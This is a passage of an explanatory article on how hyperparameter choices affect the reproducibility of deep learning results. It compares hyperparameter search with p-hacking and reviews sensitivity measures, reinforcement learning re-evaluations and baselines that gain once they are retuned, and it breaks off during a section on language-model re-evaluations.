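# Hyperparameter sensitivity, the reproducibility of deep learning results, and the comparison with p-hacking

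## Hyperparameters, reproducibility and p-hacking

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers. Most of its claims rest on experiments in which researchers train two networks, score both on the same data and report which did better. Before each training run, they must choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of the steps in which training proceeds. Some published results hold only under particular hyperparameters and vanish or reverse under others. A result's hyperparameter sensitivity is how much it changes when the hyperparameters change. This sensitivity affects reproducibility, which is roughly whether other people can arrive at the same finding. Some critics have likened the search for good hyperparameters to p-hacking, a practice best known from psychology, in which researchers try several analyses and report the one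 that gives a statistically significant result.

### How researchers produce a deep learning result

MNIST is a public collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and the task is to identify the digit in each. It serves as a benchmark, meaning that many groups use the same images and the same score, the share of digits identified correctly, to compare their results. Suppose a team has invented a new kind of layer and wants to show that a convolutional network (a neural network that scans an image with small filters) identifies digits more accurately with the layer than without it. The network without the layer is the baseline, the existing method with which the team compares its new one.

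The network is a long formula with perhaps 100,000 adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which start at random values. Training repeats a cycle, called the inner loop, thousands of times. In each cycle, the software feeds the network a batch of, say, 64 images and computes a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right digits a low probability. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that would lower the loss, using the update $w \leftarrow w - \eta g$, where $w$ is the weight, $g$ is the slope of the loss at the current value of $w$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

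The weights are learned from the data, but the team chooses the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes through the images before training starts. A toy case shows why the learning rate matters so much. Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and loss $w^2/2$. The slope is $w$, so each step multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The best value of $w$ is zero. With $\eta = 0.1$, the weight shrinks by a tenth at each step and soon gets close to zero. With $\eta = 0.001$, it still has 37 percent of its starting size after a thousand steps. With $\eta = 2.5$, each step multiplies it by $-1.5$, so its size grows without bound. A real loss is steep in some directions and shallow in others, so a rate that suits one direction can be far too small for another.

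In *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training*, Afzaal, Su and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on about a million captioned images, most of them from pathology. Learning rates below 0.00005 gave consistently worse results on all three evaluation datasets.

A configuration is one complete set of hyperparameter values. To choose a configuration, the team trains the network from scratch with one set of values, scores it, and repeats this with others. This process is called the outer loop, or hyperparameter search. The search space is the range of configurations the team may try, and the tuning budget is the number it tries or the computing time it uses.

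There are several ways to run the outer loop. In a grid search, the team lists a few values for each hyperparameter and trains every combination, so five learning rates and four batch sizes make 20 runs, and a third hyperparameter with three values makes 60. A random search draws each configuration at random from the search space. Twenty random draws try 20 different learning rates where the 20-run grid tried five, which is an advantage if the learning rate matters much more than the batch size. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next configuration. Many researchers adjust values by hand. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley (2023), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, cite a survey that put the manually tuned share of hyperparameters at around 45 percent for two leading conferences, NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020. Different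 search methods end at different "best" values, so the choice of method can itself change a result.

The team also has to divide its images. A common division of MNIST puts 50,000 in the training set, 10,000 in the validation set and 10,000 in the test set. The inner loop uses only the training set. The outer loop compares configurations by their scores on the validation set. After choosing a configuration, the team scores that network on the test set, ideally only once, and publishes the result.

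We use three sets because a network can memorise its training images, which makes its training score a poor guide to how it will do on new digits. The validation score has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the team picked the configuration that happened to do well on those particular 10,000 images. The test set remains a fair measure only as long as nobody uses it to choose anything. A team that looks at test scores while choosing a learning rate is using the test set as a second validation set.

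Chance also affects a network's score. The starting weights and the order of the training images are random, and some networks switch off random units during training. A single number, the seed, fixes all these choices, and changing it gives a somewhat different network and score. The difference is usually small, but it can be very large. Gundersen and colleagues describe an experiment by Pham and co-workers in which 16 identical training runs of one model ended with test accuracies from 9 to 99 percent, where random guessing among ten digits would give about 10 percent. Pham's group also surveyed 900 people and found that 84 percent were unsure or unaware that the implementation of an experiment causes variation. Fixing the seed does not remove all the variation. Graphics processors, the chips used for most training, add numbers in parallel and round the results, and Afzaal and colleagues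 list this rounding among the reasons two runs of the same program can give different results.

### What it means to reproduce a result

Suppose the team reports 99.0 percent accuracy with the new layer and 98.5 percent without it, and concludes that the layer improves digit recognition. How another group should reproduce this result depends on what "reproduce" means in its field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* notes that in computational fields the word often means repeating the computation from shared data and code, while in psychology it may mean doing the whole experiment again.

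Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis (2016), in *What does research reproducibility mean?*, separated three levels of reproducibility. Methods reproducibility is getting the same result by following the same procedure with the same data and tools. In the digit example, the second group downloads the team's code and settings, runs them and gets 99.0 and 98.5. Results reproducibility is getting similar results in an independent study that follows the original closely. The group writes its own program from the published description, trains with the published settings and new seeds, and gets perhaps 98.9 and 98.4. Inferential reproducibility is reaching the same conclusion from independent work, possibly with different tools and methods. The group tests the layer with its own methods and hyperparameters, and also finds that the layer helps.

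The first level is by far the easiest to check and, according to the commentary *Reproducible image handling and analysis*, the only one that anybody can feasibly verify before publication. The second can take a lot of work even for a famous result. Gundersen and colleagues give the example of the 1998 finding by Yann LeCun and co-workers that a convolutional network outperforms a dense one (a plainer network where every unit connects to every unit of the next layer) on MNIST. LeCun's group published the images but no code, so anyone confirming the finding has to rebuild both networks first.

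Success at the first level does not carry over to the third. Suppose someone trained both of the team's networks at four learning rates, with many seeds each, and got these average accuracies (the numbers are invented):

| Learning rate | Without the new layer | With the new layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| 0.03 | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 96.1% | 98.2% |

The team trained both networks at a learning rate of 0.03. Because that rate is written into the code, anyone who reruns it will see the same half-point gain, or 50 more correct digits out of 10,000. But the conclusion depends on that one choice. At 0.01 the baseline is very slightly ahead, and when each network is trained at its own best rate, they tie at 99.0%.

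The team hid nothing and reported its numbers correctly. The layer does help at a learning rate of 0.03, but the broader claim that it improves digit recognition is wrong. The table instead shows that the layer makes the network less sensitive to its learning rate, which might be quite useful but isn't what the team published.

Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, distinguish verifying a result from verifying a conclusion. They credit machine learning with excellent habits for verifying results, such as making code and data public, but argue that generally useful findings require verifying conclusions. Gundersen and colleagues make the related point that fixing the seed produces the same outcome every time but does not show that the finding is robust.

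Even reproduction in the ordinary sense often fails. Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen (2026), in *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, cite an attempt to reproduce the 30 most cited AI studies, which had an average success rate of 50 percent, and an estimate of 63.5 percent for machine learning. From their own review of 918 papers published from 2022 to 2024, they estimate that 71 percent of empirical studies publish their code. The implementation was the worst documented item, followed by configurations, meaning the hyperparameter values and how the researchers arrived at them.

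They also compared their ratings with the results of 22 earlier reproduction attempts, each limited to 40 working hours. Attempts on papers with poorly documented configurations succeeded less often (a correlation of −0.32, on a scale from −1 to 1), though with only 22 cases this is suggestive at best. These figures measure whether outsiders could recover a finding from what its authors had shared. Whether the finding would hold with a different learning rate is a harder test, which they don't cover.

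A conclusion can also hold when the number changes. A project in the social and behavioural sciences gave the data from 100 published papers to more than 450 independent researchers and asked them to test one claim from each. According to the summary in *Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), 74 percent of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34 percent came close to the original effect size.

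### What p-hacking is

Researchers use a significance test to judge whether chance alone could easily have produced what they observed. Suppose 20 people listen to one song and 20 to another, and the two groups' averages on some measure then differ. The null hypothesis is that the choice of song makes no difference. The p value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, a p value of 0.05 or less counts as statistically significant.

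When there is no effect, every p value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons explain in *P-Curve* that p therefore falls at or below 0.05 in 5 percent of tests, at or below 0.04 in 4 percent, and so on. With the conventional significance threshold of 0.05, researchers accept that someone who studies effects that do not exist will get a false positive about once in 20 studies.

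But it is the rate for a single test. If a researcher runs $k$ independent tests of effects that do not exist, each has a 0.95 chance of correctly showing nothing, and all of them do so with probability $0.95^k$. The chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

which comes to about 23 percent for 5 tries and 64 percent for 20. It passes one half at the fourteenth. If the researcher then reports only the test that "worked", the reader sees an ordinary p value below 0.05 and has no way of knowing about the rest.

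Simonsohn and colleagues named this behaviour p-hacking in a 2014 paper, though others had already described it under names such as data snooping and significance chasing. People had long worried about failed studies that stay in the file drawer, but were reassured that it takes about 20 studies of a non-existent effect to yield one false positive. Simonsohn and colleagues pointed out that a researcher can file away failed analyses instead of failed studies. Analyses take almost no effort, and one dataset can supply dozens.

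The standard demonstration of p-hacking is *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011). It uses the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the choices a study leaves open, where more than one option is defensible. Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 experiments on random numbers, with no real effect and usually 20 observations in each of two groups, and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses gave p < 0.05.

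| What the simulated researcher may do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Measure two related outcomes; test each one and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails, and test again | 7.7% |
| Analyse with or without gender, or its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| The first two practices together | 14.4% |
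| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

The formula is only a rough guide to these figures because tests on the same data overlap, which makes the false positive rate rise more slowly as tests are added. Three independent tests would give a rate of 14 percent, while the three tests in the first row give 9.5 percent. Checking the data very often raises the rate more than the second row suggests. A simulated researcher who started with 10 observations per group, tested after each additional one and gave up at 50 got a false positive 22 percent of the time.

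Simmons and colleagues then did it with real people. They reported that, among 20 undergraduates, those who had listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than those who had listened to an instrumental piece (p = 0.040, adjusted for father's age). Everything they reported was true, but they left out that there had been 34 participants and a third song, that they had asked about a dozen questions and could have used several of the answers as controls, and that they had checked for significance after roughly every ten people. Without the adjustment for father's age, p was 0.33.

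P-hacking doesn't require dishonesty. Simmons and colleagues found that researchers in about 30 journal articles on reaction times discarded responses as "too fast" below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, among other rules. Each cut-off is reasonable, and a researcher who hopes for an effect will tend to believe that the cut-off that produces it is the right one. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) later recalled that everybody had known such practices were wrong, but had thought they were about as wrong as jaywalking until the simulations suggested they were more like bank robbery.

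Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) objects that the 61 percent figure assumes a researcher who combines all four practices in every study, which it regards as fraud that the profession tolerates. This is a fair objection to reading the figure as an estimate of how much of the literature is false. It doesn't affect the calculation, though, and each practice on its own gives a false-positive rate of 8 to 13 percent, compared with the nominal 5 percent.

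HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known, is a related practice. Norbert Kerr defined it in *HARKing* (1998) as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if one had held it beforehand.

Psychology's replication crisis followed. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, repeated 100 published studies and got significant results in 36 percent of them, compared with 97 percent of the originals, according to the abstract in Science in the Classroom's *Good science is reproducible science*. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covered a wider set of fields, and its replications supported 151 of 274 claims, or 55 percent.

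## How much a result depends on its hyperparameters, and how to measure it

Researchers call a result sensitive in three situations. To distinguish them, let $s(m, h, t)$ be the average score, over many seeds, of method $m$ with configuration $h$ on task $t$.

- One method's score changes with its settings. While the method and the task stay the same, $s(m, h, t)$ rises and falls as $h$ moves through the search space. In the invented digit example, the network without the new layer scores anywhere from 96.1 to 99.0 percent, depending on the learning rate.
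- The best settings differ from task to task. The $h$ with the highest score on one task does badly on another, as when a learning rate that suits handwritten digits is far too high for X-rays.
- The ranking of methods changes. Whether $s(m_1, h_1, t)$ exceeds $s(m_2, h_2, t)$ depends on which configurations the researchers happened to choose. The new layer loses narrowly at a learning rate of 0.01 and wins clearly at 0.03.

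These don't always go together. A method can be extremely sensitive to its learning rate and still have the same best rate everywhere, so once someone finds that rate and makes it the default, no one has to tune it again. Two methods can both lose ten points at a bad learning rate and keep the same order. If two methods are nearly tied, a very small change in either score can reverse their order.

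Sensitivity also depends on the search space. Any method looks sensitive if the space includes absurd values, like the learning rate of 2.5 that made the toy model's weight grow without bound. A claim about sensitivity should therefore specify the range of values and the tasks.

A sensitive result can still be true for its own settings, as the digit example showed. If a team claims only that its program can reach 99 percent, one configuration that does so is enough evidence. But if the ranking of two methods flips within the sensible range of settings, it doesn't support the wider claim that one method is better than the other, because the gain depends on the method and its settings together. A claim that the method will work on new problems is also weakened if the team had to find new settings for every problem it tried.

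### Early evidence from reinforcement learning

Much of the early evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers often test agents on simulated robots such as Hopper, a single leg that has to hop forward without falling over, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. The score, called the return, is the total reward in one attempt and has no obvious maximum.

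Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, took four popular algorithms (TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR), started from default settings and changed one thing at a time, with five seeds for each variation. The most dramatic change came from the size of the policy network, which picks the agent's actions. These are average final returns on Hopper:

| Algorithm | Two layers of 64 units | Layers of 400 and 300 units |
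|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2790 | 61 |
| TRPO | 2828 | 2909 |
| ACKTR | 1608 | 2577 |

PPO is about level with TRPO and well ahead of ACKTR with the small network, but with the large one it learns almost nothing and ACKTR is far ahead. On HalfCheetah, the same change lowered PPO's score from 2201 to −1180. Enlarging PPO's other network, which predicts future reward, barely changed its score on Hopper (2790 against 2704).

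The collapse probably happened because the updates were too large. PPO is meant to change the agent's behaviour only a little at each update, but with the large network each update changed it about 34 times as much on average (by KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). Henderson and colleagues suggest that the larger network may need a different learning rate or a different limit on each update. The result of 61 is therefore good evidence that a researcher who switches to a bigger network and changes nothing else may end up with a useless baseline, but it is poor evidence that PPO can't use large networks.

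They found similar problems with the scale of the rewards. Some researchers multiply every reward by a constant, often 0.1, before training DDPG. On HalfCheetah, DDPG failed to learn with constants below 0.01, but the effect was inconsistent between environments. It also changed when the network included layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network.

Different implementations of the same algorithm also scored very differently. Henderson and colleagues ran three public TRPO programs with the same hyperparameters on HalfCheetah and got average returns of 1939, 834 and 205. A paper that reports beating TRPO might have beaten any one of these. Even when they split ten runs of a single program, differing only in their seeds, into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves were clearly different.

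Five seeds and mostly two environments are limited evidence, but later, larger work points the same way. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) drew on more than 250,000 experiments in five simulated control tasks. It found that performance depends surprisingly heavily on the distribution of the agent's actions before any training. It also cites a study by Engstrom and co-workers, who concluded that details of the code, rather than the algorithm's main idea, account for most of the performance difference between PPO and TRPO. PPO's reputation rested partly on that difference.

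*Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes deep RL algorithms as notorious for performing differently after slight changes to their settings. How sensitive they are depends heavily on the task. In *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026), HalfCheetah was the most sensitive of four tasks, while InvertedPendulum, a simple balancing task, stayed stable across most of the range. Most algorithms in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) were mainly sensitive to one to three hyperparameters, but these often differed between datasets, so researchers cannot rely on one fixed list of settings to watch.

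Reinforcement learning is probably an extreme case, since the agent's behaviour determines the data it learns from, and a bad start can lead to worse data and further poor learning. But rankings also flip in language modelling. Ning, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effect of Hyperparameters in Language Modeling for Computational Linguistics*, replicated three studies in which researchers had trained language models to examine their linguistic behaviour. Modest hyperparameter changes within a practical range altered some of the qualitative conclusions and could even reverse the ranking of models. Ning, Zhu and colleagues warn that the earlier findings may reflect how well each model happened to train, not what that kind of model is inclined to learn.

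### Putting a number on sensitivity

Henderson's experiments show that hyperparameters matter, but they do not give a measure of sensitivity that can be compared between algorithms. This has become a bigger problem as algorithms have gained hyperparameters. Q-learning (1989) has 3, DQN (2013) has 16, Rainbow (2017) has 25 and DreamerV3 (2023) has 41, not counting those that set the shape of the network. These counts come from *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024), which proposes such a measure.

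They call an algorithm sensitive if it needs a great deal of tuning on each task to do well, and insensitive if some fixed configuration does well on all of them. The calculation starts from the average return during training, over many seeds. Raw returns are no use for comparing tasks, because a good one is above 2000 on HalfCheetah and about 35 on Swimmer, another simulated robot. So for each task $t$, Adkins and colleagues pool the scores of all the algorithms and configurations they ran, find the 5th and 95th percentiles, $p_5(t)$ and $p_{95}(t)$, and rescale:

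$$z(m, h, t) = \frac{s(m, h, t) - p_5(t)}{p_{95}(t) - p_5(t)}$$

A return at the 5th percentile becomes 0 and one at the 95th becomes 1. If those percentiles were 100 and 2100, a return of 1700 would become 0.8. The best runs score slightly above 1.

The sensitivity of method $m$ over a set of $T$ tasks is then

$$\Phi(m) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \max_{h} z(m, h, t) \;-\; \max_{h} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} z(m, h, t)$$

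The first term is the average score when the researcher picks the best configuration separately for each task. The second is the average score of the best single configuration, used on every task. Suppose a method has only two possible settings and there are two tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Setting B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Best setting for each task | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 |

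A researcher who tunes for each task uses setting A on the first task and setting B on the second, and averages 0.80. One who has to use one setting for both tasks picks B and averages 0.65. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15.

Suppose a rival method scores 0.70 on both tasks whatever its settings. The method in the table beats it by 0.80 to 0.70 if users tune for each task, and loses by 0.65 to 0.70 if they don't. Both comparisons are correct, and if a paper reports only one, readers have to guess the other.

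$\Phi$ is never negative, and it is zero whenever one setting is best on every task, so it only measures how much the best settings differ between tasks. If setting A scored 0.9 and 0.8 on two tasks and setting B scored 0.1 on both, $\Phi$ would be zero even though B is much worse. Drawing configurations at random and looking at the whole spread of scores would show the gap. Adkins and colleagues consider that approach but set it aside because practitioners don't tune that way. That seems fair for a lab that is running a search anyway, but the spread is more relevant to someone who has to guess the settings.

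The same $\Phi$ can also hide very different amounts of work. One algorithm may need careful tuning of a single hyperparameter, and another of a dozen that interact. Adkins and colleagues therefore add a second measure, effective hyperparameter dimensionality, which is the smallest number of hyperparameters that a researcher must tune for each task to reach 95 percent of the fully tuned score. All the others stay at the values they have in the best single configuration. If $n$ is the number of hyperparameters and $k$ is the largest number that can stay fixed while the average still reaches the 95 percent mark, the dimensionality is

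$$d = n - k$$

In the example, the threshold is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. Using setting B on every task averages 0.65, which is below the threshold, so at least one hyperparameter has to change between tasks. If A and B differ only in their learning rates, $d$ is 1, no matter how many other hyperparameters the method has.

### What happened when they measured PPO

Adkins and colleagues compare versions of an algorithm on a chart with sensitivity on the horizontal axis and the per-task tuned score on the vertical axis. The original algorithm is at the centre, and a diagonal line through it shows where both quantities change by the same amount. They mark five regions on the chart. The last column of the table below follows from the formula, since the score of the best single configuration is the tuned score minus $\Phi$.

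| Region | Score when tuned for each task | Sensitivity | Score with the best single setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| 2 | Higher | Higher, by less than the score rises | Higher |
| 3 | Lower | Lower, by more than the score falls | Higher |
| 4 | Higher | Higher, by more than the score rises | Lower |
| 5 | Lower | Higher | Lower |

Region 4 is the awkward one, because a modification there looks like an improvement in the usual benchmark table, where researchers have tuned everything for each task, but would do worse than the original with one configuration shared across tasks. Adkins and colleagues say such a method may still be adequate for someone who only wants the highest score on a particular benchmark and can tune freely.

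They tested this on PPO and six variants that each normalise (rescale) some quantity during training. They varied four hyperparameters: the learning rates of PPO's two networks, the strength of a bonus for trying varied actions, and $\lambda$, which controls how PPO estimates the value of an action. Five values of each gave $5^4 = 625$ configurations. Running each configuration 200 times for all seven algorithms on five simulated robots took over 4.3 million runs and about four and a half years of computing time on one graphics processor.

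None of the variants both raised performance and lowered sensitivity. Three of them rescale the advantage, PPO's estimate of how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour, and all three raised both the tuned score and sensitivity. The common version, which standardises the advantages within each small batch, gained more in score than in sensitivity and fell in region 2. The other two, which divide the advantages by a measure of the spread of returns, fell in region 4. Both came from DreamerV3, along with other tricks that people had recommended for reducing hyperparameter sensitivity. Of the remaining variants, compressing the targets of PPO's prediction network lowered the score and may have raised sensitivity slightly, and normalising the agent's observations may have lowered sensitivity slightly, but the uncertainty was too wide to tell.

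When plain PPO was tuned for each task, the best strength for the variety bonus was 0.001 on Hopper and Swimmer, 0.01 on Ant and HalfCheetah, and 0.1 on Walker2d. The best value differed by a factor of 100 even though the five tasks are fairly similar, since each involves making a simulated body move forward.

The most important hyperparameter also depended on the variant. When only one could be tuned for each task, the best choice was $\lambda$ for plain PPO and the learning rate of the prediction network for the two spread-based variants. One of the spread-based variants also needed more hyperparameters tuned than plain PPO did to reach its 95 percent mark, and its rank against plain PPO changed with the number tuned.

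Successive learning rates in the grid differed by a factor of ten, so a finer grid might turn up a better shared configuration. The measure also depends on the choice of tasks. Adkins and colleagues note that someone could make an algorithm look less sensitive by adding tasks on which every configuration does well. But when they left out each of the five tasks in turn, the variants mostly stayed in the same regions, so I would trust the regions more than the exact distances.

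### Comparing algorithms with one shared configuration

If a result that needs separate tuning for each task is less useful, one response is to forbid the tuning. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, do this in four steps:

1. Run every configuration on every task, with only a few seeds (three, in their tests).
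2. Put the scores on a common scale. Each score becomes the share of all runs on that task, by any algorithm with any configuration, that did worse.
3. Pick the one configuration with the highest average over all the tasks.
4. Run that configuration again on every task, with many new seeds, and report those scores.

The difference between the usual score and this one is essentially Adkins's $\Phi$ on another scale. Patterson and colleagues measured it for four algorithms on six small classic tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The drop was substantial, almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 in some simulated experiments. One algorithm, DeepQ, seemed reliable when they tuned it for each task, but with a single shared configuration it did worse on two of the six tasks than an agent acting at random.

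The drop was larger for the two algorithms with 72 candidate configurations than for the two with 48. That makes sense, because a larger search gives separate tuning more configurations to choose from. A score drop is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many configurations were searched.

The procedure also needs few tuning runs to find the correct overall order of the algorithms. Patterson and colleagues ran every configuration 250 times to establish the true order of the four algorithms on each task, then simulated 10,000 papers that tuned for each task with far fewer runs. With three runs per configuration, the order was wrong in 47 percent of the simulated papers on Acrobot and 54 percent on Cliff World. On Acrobot, the error rate was still 22 percent with 30 runs and fell to 1 percent with 100. When the simulated papers used the shared-configuration procedure, with three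 tuning runs and 250 runs for the final evaluation, all 10,000 had the correct overall order.

The comparison isn't quite like for like, because an overall order averaged across six tasks is easier to get right than the order on any one task. Patterson and colleagues say that their procedure gives less consistent conclusions about individual tasks. It does answer the broader question with less processor time, about 1,760 hours against 2,210 for separate tuning with ten runs. That advantage disappears if researchers also tune on fewer tasks. When Patterson and colleagues chose configurations on two random tasks and tested them on all six, the order of the algorithms varied a great deal from one simulated paper to the next.

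Patterson and colleagues also used the procedure to test whether the type of exploration noise matters in DDPG, which adds random noise to its actions so that the agent explores. Its inventors used noise in which each value depends on the last. Later researchers switched to independent noise and said it made no difference, but published no evidence. Patterson and colleagues tried 36 configurations on 28 tasks, chose one for each type of noise and ran it 30 times per task. They found no meaningful difference overall. The original noise did better on 10 of the 28 tasks, with a large gain on only one, so a researcher who tested on a few tasks could have reached either conclusion.

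### Implementations, software and search grids

A result can also depend on how the program is written, which software runs the finished model and how the search is done. These choices can change it in the same ways as the configuration can.

The three TRPO programs tested by accident how much the code matters, and Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested it deliberately in *The Implementation Lottery*. They wrote down ideas for improving a classifier, such as a rule for when to stop training, and had AI agents write many independent programs for each idea. Over 3,048 attempts on 31 datasets, the accuracy of programs that followed the same description typically had a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

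They then imitated an automated research system by scoring five programs for each idea on development data, choosing the idea with the best average and keeping its best program. On new test data, the chosen programs beat the baseline by an average of 0.48 points in one of their two set-ups, while fresh programs for the same ideas beat it by only 0.10. In the other set-up, where the agents had more freedom, the gains were 0.80 and 0.35. A good part of the gain therefore came from the particular program, and a reader who implemented the idea from its description would not get that part.

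However, a few datasets supplied most of the total advantage, and in the typical dataset the chosen program's advantage was only about 0.03 points. The team found no clear difference in its main tests, which compared different ways of using several programs to choose between ideas. The classifiers were gradient-boosted trees on tabular data, not neural networks, but deep learning is probably affected too. *Improving the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Software* (Ravi, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt by Pouchard and co-workers to move a simple neural network between TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two best-known deep learning libraries. They could not reproduce its performance in either direction, even with the same seed and data.

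The software that runs a language model after training can also affect its scores. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested five inference engines (programs that load a trained model and generate text with it) against a reference implementation, keeping the model, prompts, numerical precision and hardware the same. On a set of school mathematics problems, one small reasoning model scored 78.5 percent with the reference and 61.9 percent with the engine Ollama.

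Most of the biggest gaps came from defaults that few users would notice. Ollama put an extra marker at the start of each prompt, and removing it raised that model's score by 7.4 points. It also penalized repeated words, which hurts a model that works through a problem step by step, and switching the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. Pape and colleagues could correct these settings, but smaller differences remained because the engines round and add numbers in different orders. Those differences shifted scores by up to a few points, in no consistent direction.

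Rankings were much more stable than scores. In 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, the models ranked in the same order as with the reference. The one reversal was on a science test with 198 questions, where a model that had led by 2.5 points (five questions) fell 0.5 points (one question) behind. Changing the engine is therefore unlikely to reverse a large gap between models, but many claimed improvements are smaller than these shifts.

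*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that even within one engine, changing only the component that computes attention (how a model relates words to one another) altered the text for 39 to 55 percent of prompts. Different text often leads to the same answer, so these percentages don't show how much scores changed. But readers usually can't check whether the engine affected a result. Pape and colleagues found that only 36 percent of 2,257 recent conference papers whose authors ran language models themselves and shared no code named the engine.

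The conclusions drawn from a model can also depend on its hyperparameters even when its score barely does. In genomics, researchers often care about which genes a classifier relies on. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, trained 10,000 logistic regression models to tell tumour tissue from normal tissue, varying the data split and the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Average accuracy differed by only 0.21 percentage points between strongly and weakly regularised models, but the highest-ranked genes were not the same. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of 100 splits for strongly regularised models and in none for weakly regularised ones.

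Bensmail then simulated researchers who train models across a grid of regularisation strengths, average the explanations and publish the top 50 genes. On average, 41 of the 50 matched those of a single model, and which model depended on where the researcher had centred the grid (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 is perfect). None of 50 simulated reports from a conventional grid included HMGCS2. A grid moved towards strong regularisation recovered about 9 of the 11 genes found only in strongly regularised models, while the conventional grid recovered about 3.

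The two lists did not point to clearly different biological processes, so their disagreement over individual genes may matter less to a biologist than it seems to. The result also comes mainly from linear models on one body of data. When Bensmail trained a deep network on the same data with different seeds, most runs produced the same explanation, and a minority produced it with the signs reversed.

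## Improvements that disappear when the baseline is tuned equally

Researchers usually work on a new method for months, trying many learning rates, network sizes and training lengths and keeping whatever works. The quickest way to get a baseline is to take its scores or settings from an earlier paper, even if that paper used different data. If the new method scores higher, they credit the whole difference to their idea, although some or all of it may come from the extra tuning.

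This can happen without bad faith. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Empirical Research in Machine Learning* that most comparisons between methods appear in papers that introduce one of them, and usually favour the new method. One reason is that authors often know their own method much better than the competing ones.

### How unequal tuning produces a gain

Suppose a digit classifier's accuracy is equally likely to be anywhere between 94 and 99 percent, depending on its configuration. A team that tries $n$ random configurations and keeps the best one can expect an accuracy of

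$$94 + 5 \cdot \frac{n}{n+1}$$

which is 96.5 percent for one try and 98.9 percent for 50. Now suppose the team tries 50 configurations of its new method but fewer of the baseline. The table shows how many points better the new method will appear to be if it is really just as good as the baseline, and if it is really half a point worse under every configuration.

| Baseline configurations tried | Apparent gain if the methods are equally good | Apparent gain if the new method is half a point worse |
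|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.40 | +1.90 |
| 5 | +0.74 | +0.24 |
| 10 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| 50 | 0 | −0.50 |

The worse method appears to beat the baseline by almost two points if the baseline gets only one try. Eight tries would be enough for the baseline to score higher.

Running more seeds doesn't correct for unequal tuning. If each accuracy is already an average over many seeds, repeating both final runs a hundred times will only measure the same misleading gap more precisely.

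A copied configuration is normally better than a random one because somebody chose it for a similar problem, so real gaps should be smaller than those in the first row. But several groups have properly retuned old baselines, and some of the gaps they found were very large.

### Re-evaluations from 2017 to 2020

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared three designs for networks that predict the next word of a text. The LSTM dates from 1997 and was often the baseline. The recurrent highway network (RHN) was a recent design with state-of-the-art results. The third design, NAS, came from an automated search.

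Melis and colleagues gave the designs the same number of weights and used an automatic tuner to adjust the learning rate, several kinds of dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and a few other hyperparameters. For one LSTM this took about 1,500 trials. The table gives their results on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. The scores are perplexities, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

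| Design | Published score (24 to 28 million weights) | Score after tuning (24 million weights) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last to first. Melis and colleagues considered a gap of 1.0 reliable in these experiments. Another group, working in parallel, got 57.3 from its own LSTM of the same size.

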